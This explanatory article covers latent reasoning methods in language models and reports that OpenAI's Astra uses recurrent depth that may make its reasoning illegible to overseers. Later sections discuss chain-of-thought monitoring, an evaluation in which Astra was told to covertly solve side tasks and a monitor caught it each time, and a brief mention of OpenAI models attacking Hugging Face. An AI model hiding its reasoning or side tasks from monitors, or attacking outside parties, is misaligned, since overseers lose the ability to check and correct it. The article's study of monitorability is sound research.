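This can help with problems that require a search. Suppose Alex is a zib, and every zib is both a fep and a gor, but only one of these leads to the fact in the question. A model that writes its steps has to pick one and may reach a dead end, while a vector can represent both until later steps rule one out. On ProsQA, a set of puzzles like this with up to six steps, GPT-2 did better with continuous thoughts than with written steps. The version that wrote its steps often invented links that weren't in the puzzle.

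However, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, found that disturbing Coconut's continuous thoughts hardly changed its output, while disturbing written steps did change the output. The model also relied on shortcuts in biased test data. Continuous thoughts, like written ones, may contribute little to the answer.

Coconut was also weaker at mathematics. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that it scored 33.2% on GSM8K with Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 58.4% for written steps. Training is slow because a solution with n continuous thoughts takes n + 1 sequential passes. It also becomes unstable as the number of thoughts grows. According to *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026), the vectors become increasingly alike until they no longer carry distinct meanings. The same problem affects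 CODI, a method that trains one model to reason both with and without words, using its reasoning in words to train its reasoning without them.

*SIM-CoT* (2025) deals with this by giving every continuous thought its own target. During training, a second network tries to reconstruct the corresponding written step from each continuous thought. This raised Coconut's score with Llama-3.2-1B to 42.2%, still well below the score with written steps. As in the multiplication experiment, the model learned more when training specified the intermediate results as well as the answer.

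Looped transformers have come closer to matching written reasoning. In *Bridging the Gap*, a looped version of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 68.1% on GSM8K, compared with 68.4% with written steps and 55.9% for CODI. Its reasoning took 141 milliseconds, compared with 964 for written steps. GSM8K problems are short, so the result doesn't show whether a loop could replace a trace of several thousand tokens.

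For harder problems, *LaTER* (2026) has the model explore in continuous states, then write out a solution to check its work. Without extra training, this raised Qwen3-14B's score on AIME 2025 from 70.0% to 73.3%, a difference of one problem, and cut the average number of tokens from 15,730 to 10,661. Fine-tuning raised the score to 80.0%, but some of that gain may come from the new training data.

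There is a theoretical reason to divide the work this way. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a proof that high certainty in a continuous state allows precise calculation but discourages exploration. Keeping several options open helps with search but not with exact arithmetic.

### The reports about OpenAI's Astra

On September 1, 2026, two days before GPT-6 Astra came out, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a new technique had improved the model but would make it reveal less of its thinking. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that the technique was recurrent depth and that the claim came from one anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* adds that The Information compared the technique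 to a design that Geiping and colleagues published in 2025.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, didn't deny this, and said that Astra's depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, each token gets at most twice as many sequential operations as in GPT-4, a model from 2023, and Astra would still have to write out long calculations. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* that OpenAI's researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later.

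The evidence about other companies is weaker. The headline of The Information's *New Reasoning Strategies Sweep Through OpenAI, Other Developers* suggests that the change goes beyond OpenAI, but it doesn't show which methods the other developers use.

Firmer evidence shows that Astra can do much more without written reasoning than earlier models. OpenAI found this in its own tests with reasoning switched off, including on tasks where the model had to answer immediately with a number. The UK AI Security Institute estimated the length, in minutes, of competition mathematics problems that a model could solve with a 50% success rate without written reasoning. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

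Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of this improvement comes from looping. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) credits better pretraining for models' growing ability to work without written reasoning. A model without looping can also carry out more steps between tokens if it has more layers or better training.

### Reasoning that people can't read

Hidden reasoning is commercially attractive. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, and competitors can't train their own models on reasoning that never appears as text. But developers can't read this reasoning either. Researchers use the term "neuralese" for reasoning in internal states that people can't understand.

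Korbak and colleagues' case for monitoring written reasoning depends on the limit on depth, and every extra pass through a loop raises that limit. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Several other experts were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further.

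So far, the limit seems to hold for long problems. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve mathematics problems while it worked on software. The problems normally took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that could read its reasoning and actions caught it every time.

Researchers may also learn to translate internal states into words. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) notes that the network SIM-CoT uses in training can later help people interpret the model's continuous thoughts. But that network learned to reproduce steps from written solutions, so it could miss anything those solutions didn't contain. Bai and colleagues studied a model with only two layers and knew exactly which products to look for, but they still describe their account of it as partial.
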